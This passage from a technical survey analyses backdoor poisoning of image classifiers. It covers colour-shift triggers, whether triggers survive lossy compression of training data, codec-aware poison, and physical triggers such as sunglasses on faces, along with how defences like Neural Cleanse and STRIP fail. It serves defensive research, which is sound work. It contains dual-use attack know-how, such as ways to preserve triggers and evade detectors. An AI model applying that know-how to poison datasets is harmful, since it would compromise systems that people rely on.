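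**Spectral Signatures.** Jiang and colleagues plotted the scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered pictures from each data set and found no clear separation. This test is harder for the defender than their own attack, because a smaller share of the pictures is poisoned. Only one picture in eleven carried the trigger in the test. In the attack, a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 means 2,500 poisoned pictures, all with the target label, so they would make up about a third of the pictures labelled as aeroplanes. By Tran and colleagues' condition, the averages of the two groups have to lie about 8.1$\sigma$ apart for guaranteed separation at one in eleven, but only 4.2$\sigma$ at one in three.

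A full test would remove the highest-scoring pictures and retrain the network. At this poisoning rate, this might fail for a different reason. The usual rule is to discard 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned pictures from every class, or 3,750 out of roughly 5,000, leaving little data for retraining.

### Defences that change the colours

The operations in the main table have little to do with colour, with the possible exception of the DeepSweep transformations. Jiang and colleagues therefore added two defences aimed at their own attack. The first randomly shifts the colours of each incoming picture by up to 0.1 on each component, since the defender does not know which tint to undo. Over 50 repetitions, the ASR sometimes dropped a lot and sometimes stayed high or even rose, and clean accuracy also varied. They found that the shift helped only when it happened to go in the opposite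 direction to the trigger.

The second defence varies hue and saturation by up to 30% during training so that the classifier learns to rely less on colour. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 91.09%, and it ranged from 81.62% to 96.80% depending on which of six colour systems the attacker used to define the shift. The defence does not vary brightness, so it leaves a usable part of the trigger untouched. The appendix reports that a shift in brightness alone reached an ASR of 99.31% on greyscale images of handwritten digits.

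The journal version gives average results for both defences and adds others. These are for CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.77% | 97.55% |
| Random colour shift, up to 0.1 | 81.79% | 83.14% |
| Random colour shift, up to 0.2 | 72.60% | 64.21% |
| Hue and saturation changes in training | 88.17% | 91.09% |
| Grey, then recoloured by a network trained on the poisoned data | 85.35% | 7.32% |
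| Grey, then recoloured by a network trained on the clean data | 87.52% | 4.22% |
| Grey, then recoloured by a network trained on other pictures | 76.05% | 5.77% |

(For random shifts on CIFAR-100, the journal version lists a clean accuracy of 75.09%, which is higher than the 65.86% with no defence. The columns for clean accuracy and ASR are probably swapped.)

Random shifting cut the ASR by nearly twice as many points as it cut clean accuracy, but even with the stronger version, the classifier was unreliable and the attack still worked on most pictures. Turning the picture grey and recolouring it worked far better. A colouring network predicts colours from shapes, so it tends to make grass green whatever tint the attacker added. Even a network trained on the attacker's own data reduced the ASR to 7.32%.

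This defence needs more than the operations in the main table, because Jiang and colleagues also added colour changes to the classifier's training. Someone who rents a finished model could not use the defence in the same form. The classifier kept its clean accuracy only when the colouring network had been trained on similar pictures. Turning a picture grey also keeps its brightness, so the result may not apply to a trigger that mainly makes pictures lighter or darker.

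Even so, Color Backdoor came first in the original table partly because the table contains no operation that removes colour. If the table had included random colour changes, BadNets would probably have had the highest ASR under them, since its ASR stayed at 100% under such changes in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*.

### A phone lamp and three tinted lenses

The main paper says that the attack also works in the physical world and refers readers to the appendix, which describes the test in one short paragraph. The experimenters shone an iPhone 13 flashlight on objects and measured an ASR "higher than 98%" on a backdoored ImageNet model. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* shows one object with and without the light, but does not give the number of objects or photographs, the distance, or the lighting in the room. A rate above 98% would require more than 50 photographs if at least one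 failed, but could come from just five if none did.

It also does not explain how the lamp relates to the digital trigger. A flashlight brightens the near side of an object more than the far side and casts shadows, so it doesn't add the same amount to every pixel. The network may tolerate this uneven shift, or the training pictures may have included photographs taken with the lamp, which would make the test easier.

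In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues used a stop sign and three coloured lenses, which tint the whole view much more evenly than a lamp. The ASRs for the three lenses were 96.27%, 98.65% and 98.06%. A rate of 96.27% is only possible with at least 134 pictures, so this was probably a larger test, but pictures of one sign are less independent than pictures of different signs would be. The clean accuracies, between 92.10% and 93.02%, are close to those on the full digital test set, so they may come from that set and not from the camera.

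Neither test checks whether ordinary light can set off the backdoor by accident. Sunsets, street lamps and a camera's automatic colour correction all tint a whole scene. A model that responds to one tint might sometimes assign untampered pictures to the target class, which would make the attack easier to notice. To measure this, a tester could photograph ordinary objects under several kinds of light, without the trigger, and count how many pictures the model assigns to the target class.

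## Lossy compression applied to the training data

In the JPEG tests described so far, the network learned the trigger from undamaged pictures, and the experimenters compressed only the images they submitted to it afterwards. These tests show whether a defender can disable a working backdoor. An attacker who publishes a poisoned data set may fail much earlier, because people usually store and send pictures in lossy formats, which save space by discarding detail. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) therefore asked whether a backdoor forms at all if every training picture, clean or poisoned, is compressed before training.

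A codec is a pair of programs that compress a picture and restore it. A test can apply one to the training pictures, the test pictures or both:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | What a high ASR shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | Uncompressed | The attack works under ideal conditions |
| Uncompressed | Compressed | The learned trigger survives a pre-processing defence |
| Compressed | Compressed | Enough of the trigger survives for the network to learn it |
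| Compressed | Uncompressed | A network that learned from damaged triggers also reacts to intact ones |

The main results of the 2026 study appear to belong in the third row. A failure there is stronger evidence against a trigger than a failure in the second row, where the network learns an intact trigger but is tested on a damaged one. In the third row, the network could have learned the damaged version, so a low ASR means that compression left little to learn. The study has no separate results for the fourth row, which would matter to an attacker who can submit uncompressed images to the finished model.

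### Why the clean pictures need compressing too

If an experimenter compresses only the poisoned images, the trigger may not have survived compression even if the attack success rate (ASR) is 95%. Compression leaves artefacts, such as slight blockiness, and if every training image with those artefacts carries the target label, the network can learn the artefacts instead of the trigger.

In *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the poisoned pictures differed from the clean ones only in having gone through lossy compression. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on CIFAR-10, 99% on traffic signs and 100% on the CelebA faces. CelebA comes as JPEG files, so even its clean pictures had already been compressed once. A strict control therefore uses the same codec, settings and number of passes for poisoned and clean pictures.

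When Li, Chen and Chen put all the images through a shared codec, this attack's success rate was only 23.20% on CIFAR-10 and 30.84% on CelebA. *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression* (Duan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack in which JPEG compression activates the backdoor. Li, Chen and Chen got similar success rates for it, 27.10% and 28.62%, but that comparison is less fair because the original attack tunes the compression and the classifier together, while their rerun used a fixed JPEG setting.

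### How much of each attack was left

The main experiment used three attacks with faint triggers. FTrojan makes small changes at chosen spatial frequencies, BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colour levels, and WaNet bends the picture. Li, Chen and Chen resized all pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and compressed them with Mbt-2018, a learned codec, which uses a neural network trained for compression. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 for four classifier designs:

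| Attack | Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | SENet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 5% | 12.53% | 11.05% | 11.13% | 10.71% |
| BppAttack | 20% | 44.17% | 16.17% | 16.14% | 13.07% |
| WaNet | 10% | 77.58% | 51.25% | 28.05% | 16.74% |

The study describes the uncompressed ASRs as high but does not tabulate them. Nguyen and Tran reported 99.40% for WaNet, and using that as a reasonable reference, compression lowered its ASR on ResNet-18 by about 22 points. WaNet seems fairly robust on ResNet-18, but compression almost stopped it on MobileNetV2. The ranking of the attacks is also less certain than it looks, because BppAttack used four times as much poisoned data as FTrojan.

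FTrojan may have been even less successful than the table shows. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 ranged from 10.27% to 13.94% across the study's four networks and six codecs. A minimum so close to 10% suggests that the count included pictures from the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. If so, correctly classified target pictures account for about 9.2 points of the reported 12.53%, and the ASR by the usual definition, which excludes those pictures, is about 4%.

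On traffic signs, FTrojan kept more of its effect on ResNet-18, with an ASR of 30.61%. Counting images that already belong to the target class cannot explain a figure that high, because the dataset has 43 classes. The other two attacks had somewhat lower ASRs than on CIFAR-10, at 42.25% for BppAttack and 72.32% for WaNet.

The results do not depend on the learned codec. With ordinary JPEG, the CIFAR-10 figures on ResNet-18 were 10.82%, 43.92% and 73.29%. The traffic-sign JPEGs averaged 1.9 bits per pixel, about a twelfth of the 24 bits per pixel in an uncompressed colour image.

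Compressing the training data also seems to reduce the victim's accuracy less than compressing test images alone. A clean ResNet-18 trained on JPEG images scored 91.74% on CIFAR-10, while the JPEG defence in the *Color Backdoor* tests lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. The experiments used different settings, but the difference is probably because a network handles compression better after training on compressed images. *Shield* (2018), a paper on JPEG as a defence against adversarial examples, recommends such training for this reason.

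A failed attack can still reduce the classifier's accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained without poisoned data had a clean accuracy of 93.57%, compared with 88.03% when trained on BppAttack's poisoned data and 84.72% on WaNet's. Once compression has weakened the trigger, a poisoned image is close to an ordinary image with the wrong label, and thousands of those would make any classifier less accurate. The victim might notice the drop and look for its cause.

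Li, Chen and Chen also tested two clean-label attacks on traffic signs. After compression with Mbt-2018, Sleeper Agent had an ASR of 10.04% and Narcissus 17.27%. These figures are harder to interpret because there are no uncompressed results for comparison, and clean-label attacks often start from a lower ASR. The clean accuracies, 94.95% and 94.23%, are also well below the clean model's 99.22%. Correctly labelled poison should not reduce accuracy that much, so something else in the training may have differed.

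### Why codecs remove faint triggers

A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low spatial frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high ones describe fine texture and sharp edges. JPEG does this for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, using a calculation called the discrete cosine transform. It then divides the strength $c$ of each pattern by a step size $q$ and rounds the result, so that the restored strength is

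$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{c}{q}\right)$$

The steps are larger for high frequencies, which, as *Shield* points out, contribute less to what people see.

A hypothetical trigger adds 6 to the strength of two patterns in an image, one low-frequency and one high-frequency. The codec rounds the low-frequency strength to the nearest multiple of 10. The trigger raises it from 203 to 209, which round to 200 and 210, so the difference survives. The codec rounds the high-frequency strength to the nearest multiple of 60. The trigger raises it from 8 to 14, and both round to 0, so the codec erases the difference.

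Lossy codecs discard detail that people barely notice, so they also discard triggers that attackers hide in that detail. Li, Chen and Chen support this explanation with a direct test, in which removing the high frequencies from poisoned test pictures also lowered the ASR considerably.

The idea goes back to Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They compared the average frequencies of clean and triggered pictures for eight triggers, including BadNets and Blended, and found unusually strong high frequencies every time. The causes varied:

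- A small patch has sharp edges.
- Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either one.
- Many invisible perturbations consist of fine noise to begin with.
- Triggers from a generative network inherit traces of the way such networks enlarge images.

They then trained a detector on clean pictures and pictures altered with random blocks, noise, shadows or blends. It caught 98.5% of triggered pictures on average, although it had seen none of the actual triggers. The share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged varied much more. Calculated from the reported accuracies, that share was about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to traffic signs without adjustment flagged about 63% of clean pictures.

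A backdoor does not need high frequencies. Zeng, Park and colleagues also made smooth triggers without them, and the best reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.25% while clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Lossy compression would probably weaken such a trigger less than a high-frequency one.

The strength of a trigger matters as well, since a bold patch has high frequencies too strong to round away. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on test images, with networks that had learned from uncompressed poison. They used JPEG at quality 50:

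| Trigger | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | Faces, before | Faces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 6.63% | 100% | 11.45% |
| The word "TEST" | 99.84% | 85.58% | 99.75% | 96.05% |
| Pattern computed from a network | 100% | 54.73% | 99.75% | 96.55% |

The face pictures were 224 pixels wide and the CIFAR-10 pictures were 32, so image size may explain why the third trigger did so much better on faces. The visible word needed no special preparation to survive compression on either data set.

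*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) shows the effect of the rounding on another kind of poison, pictures altered to stop an image generator from learning what they depict. Before compression, the changes to pixel values clustered around two values. After JPEG compression at quality 25, they had a single bell-shaped spread, like random error. The pictures still differed from the originals, but compression had removed most of the carefully computed part of the difference.

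### Poison prepared for the codec

An attacker who knows that the training data will be compressed can design the poisoned images around the codec. Li, Chen and Chen found that this restored the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 to 94.91% for FTrojan, 96.23% for BppAttack and 98.43% for WaNet. Their own new attack reached 100%, with clean accuracy 0.29 percentage points below the clean model's. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus recovered less, reaching 45.24% and 50.26% on traffic signs.

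This attacker controls the compression of the released files. That is realistic for someone who publishes a complete data set, but less so for someone who uploads a few pictures to a website that compresses everything itself.

Some of the restored success did not come from the original triggers. When Li, Chen and Chen left out the trigger but kept the codec-aware compression, the ASR was between 40.76% and 48.00%, about half the ASR with the trigger. With ordinary compression and no trigger, it was below 1%. They conclude that the method mainly preserves the existing trigger, but the network seems to have also learned marks left by the compression, which the control was meant to rule out.

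The same problem affects a test of mixed data. The attacks stayed strong when all the clean pictures were uncompressed, with ASRs of 90.02% for the restored FTrojan and 100% for the new attack. But only the poisoned pictures had been through a codec, so compression itself could have been the trigger. The version with half of the clean pictures compressed is more informative, and it gave ASRs of 88.71% and 100%.

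A trigger designed for one codec can be much less effective under another. A version of Narcissus prepared for one learned codec had an attack success rate of 67.53% under that codec, compared with 23.54% for the ordinary version. Under a different learned codec, the prepared version's rate was 11.07%. Only one pair of codecs was tested, so this does not show that such triggers never transfer.

A defender could also compress the data again. Li, Chen and Chen tried this on traffic signs with JPEG at three quality settings, using a coarse and a fine version of their new attack:

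| ASR on traffic signs | Not recompressed | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored FTrojan | 89.34% | 25.56% | 17.87% | 10.83% |
| New attack, coarse | 100% | 97.08% | 95.65% | 79.59% |
| New attack, fine | 100% | 96.57% | 88.87% | 73.27% |

Even mild recompression made the restored FTrojan largely ineffective. The new attack was weaker at quality 50 but still worked on about three in four images, and clean accuracy fell by 6.4 to 9.1 points across the three attacks.

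The study does not specify whether the recompression came before training or only at test time. The loss of accuracy suggests test time, because a clean network trained on JPEG signs scored 98.32% in another of its experiments. If so, these figures belong in the second row of the opening table, and a defender who recompressed the data before training might get a different result. One experiment clearly did alter the data before training, by smoothing every training picture with a 7-by-7-pixel filter. This reduced the ASR to 96.21% for the coarse version and 80.73% for the fine one, but the study does not report the clean accuracy after smoothing.

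Heavier compression before training has already been used against "unlearnable examples", pictures altered so that a network learns little of use from them. According to *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier method, ISS, used JPEG at quality 10 and degraded the pictures badly. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), which describes a neural network for cleaning poisoned training data, similarly objects that JPEG is fast but removes high frequencies that the classifier needs.

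A defender can also inspect the frequencies. Li, Chen and Chen trained a simple detector on clean pictures and pictures from one attack, then measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of poisoned pictures it flags and the share of clean pictures it passes. Guessing scores 50%. When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector scored 86.9% on the coarse version of the new attack, 71.0% on the fine version and 58.7% on the restored FTrojan. The detector trained on the fine version scored only 60.5% on the coarse one, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would do worse. The attacker has to choose between the fine version, which is harder to detect, and the coarse one, which loses less to recompression and smoothing.

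A detector with a balanced accuracy of 71% would not clean a data set. Suppose 500 of 10,000 training pictures are poisoned and the detector classifies 71% of each kind correctly. It removes 355 poisoned pictures and 2,755 clean ones, and the 145 poisoned pictures it misses make up 2.1% of the remaining set. On CIFAR-10, the new attack had an ASR of 98.91% even at a poisoning rate of 2%.

### Earlier attacks that resisted compression

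Before 2026, attacks described as compression-resistant generally assumed much more access. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different threat, because it attacks a learned codec by altering its encoder. Xue and colleagues attack classifiers, but they run the training. They add compressed copies of the poisoned pictures to the training set and penalise the network for representing a poisoned picture and its compressed copy differently. With random noise as the trigger on CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR after JPEG compression from 6.63% to 98.77%.

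The improved attack may not have needed control of training. It differed from the ordinary attack in both the training data and the penalty, and the paper does not test the compressed copies alone. Someone who only contributes data could also supply those copies.

The experiment also lacks the control that Li, Chen and Chen insist on. Of the 4,000 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, 3,000 were compressed and all carried the label "dog", while the clean pictures were uncompressed. The network could have learned to classify any compressed picture as a dog. Yang and colleagues got that effect with a poisoning rate of only 1%, and these 3,000 pictures are about 6% of the training set. Xue and colleagues measured clean accuracy on uncompressed pictures, which would not reveal the mistake. Running the model on compressed pictures with no trigger would show how many it classifies as dogs.

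## Everyday objects as triggers on real faces

In most of the tests so far, software added the trigger to a finished image file. An attacker can do this with pictures she uploads to a website, but to fool the camera at an office door, she would have to break into the system and edit the file before it reaches the classifier. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on attacks against programs that locate objects in a scene, argues that this need for editing weakens digital triggers in the real world.

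In a physical attack, the attacker only has to bring an object such as a pair of sunglasses into view, but she no longer controls the pixels. The sunglasses look larger as she comes closer, slip down her nose and change colour under a lamp. Li and colleagues found that moving a digital patch by a few pixels can weaken it, so a trigger that works in a digital image could easily fail in front of a camera.

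Papers report tests with both software-added triggers and real objects because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Software can add a trigger to thousands of test images in seconds, and the two versions of each image differ only in the trigger, so any change of label must come from it. Photographs with and without an object also differ in pose and light, and they take a lot of work. Yang, La and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, calculate that poisoning 5% of ImageNet with real objects would take 65,000 new pictures, and research on people or animals often needs an ethics board's approval as well. Physical tests are therefore small, but they are the only way to find out whether the attack works with real objects.

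In 2017, Gu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of an everyday object as a trigger, using a photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note on it. They had trained the network on pictures with a yellow square added by software. They scaled the square to each sign but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle, yet the network still mislabelled the sign with the real note. They give no result for an untampered network on the same photograph. In their digital tests, such a network mislabelled nearly one in five stop signs with a yellow square, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of a backdoor.

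### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020; published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021). They photographed ten volunteers (six white, three Asian and one Black) with and without seven ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took the photographs with one phone, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 showed no trigger object and 2,670 showed one, about 38 for each combination of person and object.

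Their attacker adds dirty-label photographs and has no control over training. The experiment went as follows:

1. Take a network that can already recognise faces and retrain its last two layers on 80% of the clean photographs, so that it recognises the ten volunteers.
2. Add photographs of volunteers wearing one of the objects to the training set, all labelled as the target person.
3. Measure the ASR on the remaining photographs of that object.
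4. Repeat with each of the ten volunteers as the target and average the results.

These are the averages for three network designs at a poisoning rate of 25%:

| Object | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, DenseNet | ASR, ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
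| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

Networks without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100%, so some of the successful triggers lowered clean accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Wenger and colleagues call this effect negligible, which is true of the sunglasses, but the dots and tattoos had a larger effect on some networks.

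The networks without a backdoor also had an ASR of 10%, which suggests that the count included photographs of the target person. Excluding those photographs would lower the ASR for earrings from 69% to about 66% and would hardly change the higher figures.

Wenger and colleagues report that the attacker must poison 15% to 25% of the training data. At 25%, that is roughly 143 poisoned photographs added to 428 clean ones. Because this is a large share, they also tested an attacker who controls only part of the data. They added the ten volunteers to a set of 65 public figures and chose one of the public figures as the target. The ASR on VGG16 stayed at 97% or more for the sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos, but fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape. In a further test with up to 500 people, the ASR for the sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

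An attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the object. When Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of the sunglasses and the bandana onto clean photographs and trained on those, the real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by members of the same group, an attack on lane-detection systems confirmed this with traffic cones. According to the lane-detection paper, *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), most earlier physical attacks had targeted face classifiers.

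The face experiment was smaller than its number of photographs suggests. About 240 photographs of each object were left for testing, but they showed the same ten people as the training photographs, and many were probably near-duplicates of them. The spread that Wenger and colleagues report comes from changing the target person, so it does not show how much the result would vary with ten new volunteers. In a small extra test, they filmed some of the same volunteers wearing the bandana in a new place and got an ASR of 95% on still images from the videos. This partly addresses the overlap with the training photographs, but the test included no new people.

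The experimenters also ran a small test on nine kinds of object, such as mugs and backpacks, with a smiley sticker as the trigger. Both clean accuracy and ASR were around 90% once the poisoning rate passed 5%. But the clean pictures came from ImageNet, while the experimenters photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The network could have learned to assign any picture with that background to the target class. Photographing the same objects there without the sticker would have tested this.

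### Where on the face the object sits

Wenger and colleagues suspected that the earrings failed because of their position. Heatmaps of the kind described earlier showed that the network relied on the middle of the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. Size does not explain the failure, since the earrings were not much smaller than the tattoos, which worked well.

They checked this by editing the photographs, which gave them a control that a camera could not. As they moved the earring away from the centre of the face, the ASR fell. They then compared three objects on the face and off it, placing the sunglasses and the bandana around the neck. Each cell gives clean accuracy first, then ASR:

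| Object and position | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earring, on the face | 100% / 99% | 85% / 98% | 93% / 100% |
| Earring, off the face | 91% / 69% | 88% / 58% | 63% / 86% |
| Bandana, on the face | 100% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 94% / 98% |
| Bandana, off the face | 93% / 72% | 66% / 88% | 64% / 95% |
| Sunglasses, on the face | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 95% |
| Sunglasses, off the face | 90% / 81% | 78% / 73% | 82% / 100% |

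On VGG16 and ResNet50, every object had a lower attack success rate (ASR) when it was not on the face. The DenseNet results do not fit Wenger and colleagues' conclusion that triggers fail off the face whatever the object, or their description of the results on all three networks as consistent. On DenseNet, the bandana's ASR fell by only three points, and the sunglasses worked better around the neck than on the nose.

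The object does not account for all of this success. When the trigger was off the face, the networks also tended to misclassify ordinary photographs as the target person, probably because they had learned some facial feature from the poisoned pictures instead. With earrings on DenseNet, clean accuracy was 63%. If all the errors went to the target, up to 47% of photographs without earrings would have been classified as the target, including the target's own. The same calculation for sunglasses around the neck gives at most 28%, far below the 100% ASR, so the network must have learned to react to the sunglasses or to traces of the editing.

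So position mattered, but an object off the face could still work as a trigger on one network, though it lowered clean accuracy enough that the owner would probably notice. The retraining may have exaggerated the effect of position because it changed only the last two layers. The earlier layers had learned from large collections of faces and may have passed on little information about ears and necks. A network trained from the start on poisoned data might learn an earring trigger more easily.

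### Blur, compression and noise

Wenger and colleagues added blur, JPEG compression and random noise to the test photographs, each from mild to severe, and left the training data unchanged. Blur simulates a camera that is out of focus or moving, and compression simulates a system short of storage.

The sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, kept a high ASR even when image quality was poor enough to visibly lower clean accuracy. For some of the smaller objects, ASR and clean accuracy fell together. Neither outcome would help a defender who degraded images on purpose to disable the backdoor, because clean accuracy would fall before the ASR or along with it.

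The graphs show each operation separately and do not show how often the network classified damaged photographs with no trigger object as the target. Some of the remaining ASR may therefore be confusion caused by blur alone. The experimenters also used software to add each fault to good photographs. Abbasi and colleagues conclude from the literature that object triggers are effective in many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Later experiments varied distance and lighting directly.

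### Four defences against the objects

Wenger and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse, Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and STRIP, using code from their inventors. For Neural Cleanse the table gives the share of poisoned models it flagged, and for the others the share of poisoned pictures:

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
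| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

**Neural Cleanse** flagged 10 of the 60 models (ten for each object), and nine of those 10 had dots or tape as the trigger. It assumes that a small fixed patch can imitate the trigger, but a bandana is large and hangs differently in every photograph. This does not explain why it also missed all 20 models with tattoos, which are small.

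STRIP needs a trigger that survives blending with another picture, but a tattoo or a pair of sunglasses fades. It caught between 11% and 41% of triggered photographs at a false positive rate of 5%. That is poor, but it has some value against an attacker who has to try several times. If each attempt were independent, five photographs in sunglasses would set off at least one alarm 93% of the time, against 23% for five clean photographs.

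Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both assume that a network represents poisoned and clean pictures differently. Wenger and colleagues argue that real objects break this assumption because they resemble features the network learned from clean pictures. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the network's internal responses to clean and triggered photographs. They give no such figure for a digital trigger, so it is hard to tell whether these values are unusually high. They also mention only a model with a sunglasses backdoor when describing the measurement. If they used that one model throughout, five of the six objects were not triggers in it, and the sunglasses, which were, had the lowest correlations.

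There is a simpler reason why these two methods might fail here. All the poisoned photographs carry one person's name, so their share of that person's class is much higher than 25%. With poisoning rate $\rho$ and $K$ people who have equal numbers of clean photographs, it is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/K} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.075} \approx 77\%$$

Because the poisoned photographs outnumbered the clean ones by more than three to one, Activation Clustering's size rule would treat the clean ones as poisoned. The method flagged 58% to 74% of the clean photographs, a higher percentage than it flagged of the poisoned ones. The usual rule for Spectral Signatures would discard about 215 photographs from a class of 186, so Wenger and colleagues must have used a different number. They found that retraining on the filtered data lowered the ASR by less than 2%. But finding 44% of the 143 poisoned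 photographs leaves 80, which is still over 15% of the training set and within the range where the attack works.

A digital patch at the same poisoning rate might also have evaded both methods. Wenger and colleagues did not report testing the defences against such a patch, so the experiment does not separate the effect of real objects from that of the high poisoning rate.

They also tested only detection. They left out Fine-Pruning because the defender would need clean images, although Neural Cleanse and STRIP need them too. They did not try Neural Cleanse's repair step either. The four defences date from 2018 and 2019, and newer repair methods, such as Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and FT-SAM, did not exist yet.

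### Hats and glasses that set off the backdoor by accident

A pattern of pixels in the corner of an image rarely appears by chance, but people often wear hats and glasses, so a backdoor triggered by an accessory may be activated by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing 26 accessories that were not the trigger and measured how often each one activated a backdoor. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of these accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often.

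The sunglasses backdoor reacted to the 26 accessories 20% of the time on average, and to only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses. The rates were low because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network that glasses alone did not indicate the target person. When the experimenters removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

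An attacker can use this deliberately. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the accidental activations but did not eliminate them. Without these photographs, a backdoor with an ASR of 98% may activate for anything tied around the head, and the owner might find it within days. A test that reports only the ASR and clean accuracy would not reveal this if none of the clean photographs contained similar objects.

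### Later datasets and attacks

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* avoids taking new photos by searching existing collections for objects that often appear together. If many pictures show jeans along with a guitar or a motorcycle, an attacker can relabel those pictures as the target class and make jeans the trigger. The method found usable triggers in both ImageNet and Open Images, a large collection with several labels per picture.

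The attacks on Open Images and ImageNet were weaker than those on faces. At a 20% poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was 68% on Open Images and 58% on ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by 7 and 11 points respectively. The weaker attacks are not surprising, because "jeans" covers thousands of different garments in different positions, while the ten volunteers in the face dataset shared the same few objects.

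The same four defences did badly again. Neural Cleanse identified the target in 16% of models, Activation Clustering found 9.7% of the poisoned pictures, and STRIP found 4.0%, which is no better than chance if its false positive rate was again 5%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but retraining lowered the ASR by only 4% on average. The earlier finding therefore held with different objects and no faces, but the poisoning was again heavy. With ten equal classes, a poisoning rate of 20% means that about 71% of the target class is poisoned. Testing four defences under these conditions is far from enough to support the paper's claim that physical backdoors "resist all defenses targeting digital trigger backdoors".

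Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, collected 21,238 face photographs, more than six times as many as Wenger and colleagues, but again from only ten volunteers, nine of them men and all Asian. They tested a harder attack, which is meant to make the classifier mistake one particular person for another. The poisoned photographs keep their correct labels and contain a faint computed pattern instead of sunglasses.

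The best method changed 5% of the target person's photographs by up to 16 brightness levels and reached an attack success rate between 85.0% and 99.4% for five pairs of people. Halving the permitted change lowered the rate to below 23% for four of the five pairs. The simpler approach of adding correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses failed completely for those four pairs.

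The remaining pair shows why a clean model should be tested as well. A network trained without poisoned photographs still misidentified 26.21% of the first person's photographs in sunglasses as the second person. Dao and colleagues think this happened because the second person's ordinary glasses looked like the trigger.

The same method did much worse on animals. The ASR was at most 36.3% when the trigger was a tennis ball beside a cat, even with 10% of the target class poisoned. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which a face recogniser relies on, while a ball leaves the cat in full view. This agrees with Wenger and colleagues' results on placement and is a reason not to assume that success rates on faces will hold for other tasks.

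Synthetic pictures are another way to avoid the cost. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023) uses a language model to choose a suitable object and a generative model to insert it into each picture. Yang and colleagues built on this with a system that asks a model that answers questions about images which objects would fit the pictures, then edits an existing picture or generates a new one. Another model selects the most natural results. The team prefers objects that would suit between 10% and 50% of the pictures, since a more common object would activate the backdoor too often.

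They report high success on real photographs after training on the synthetic ones, which fits Wenger and colleagues' result with pasted sunglasses. Synthetic pictures are less useful for testing, because a generated tennis ball was never photographed by a camera. An ASR measured on generated pictures is therefore a result for the digital setting, however realistic the pictures look.

### A defence built for accessories

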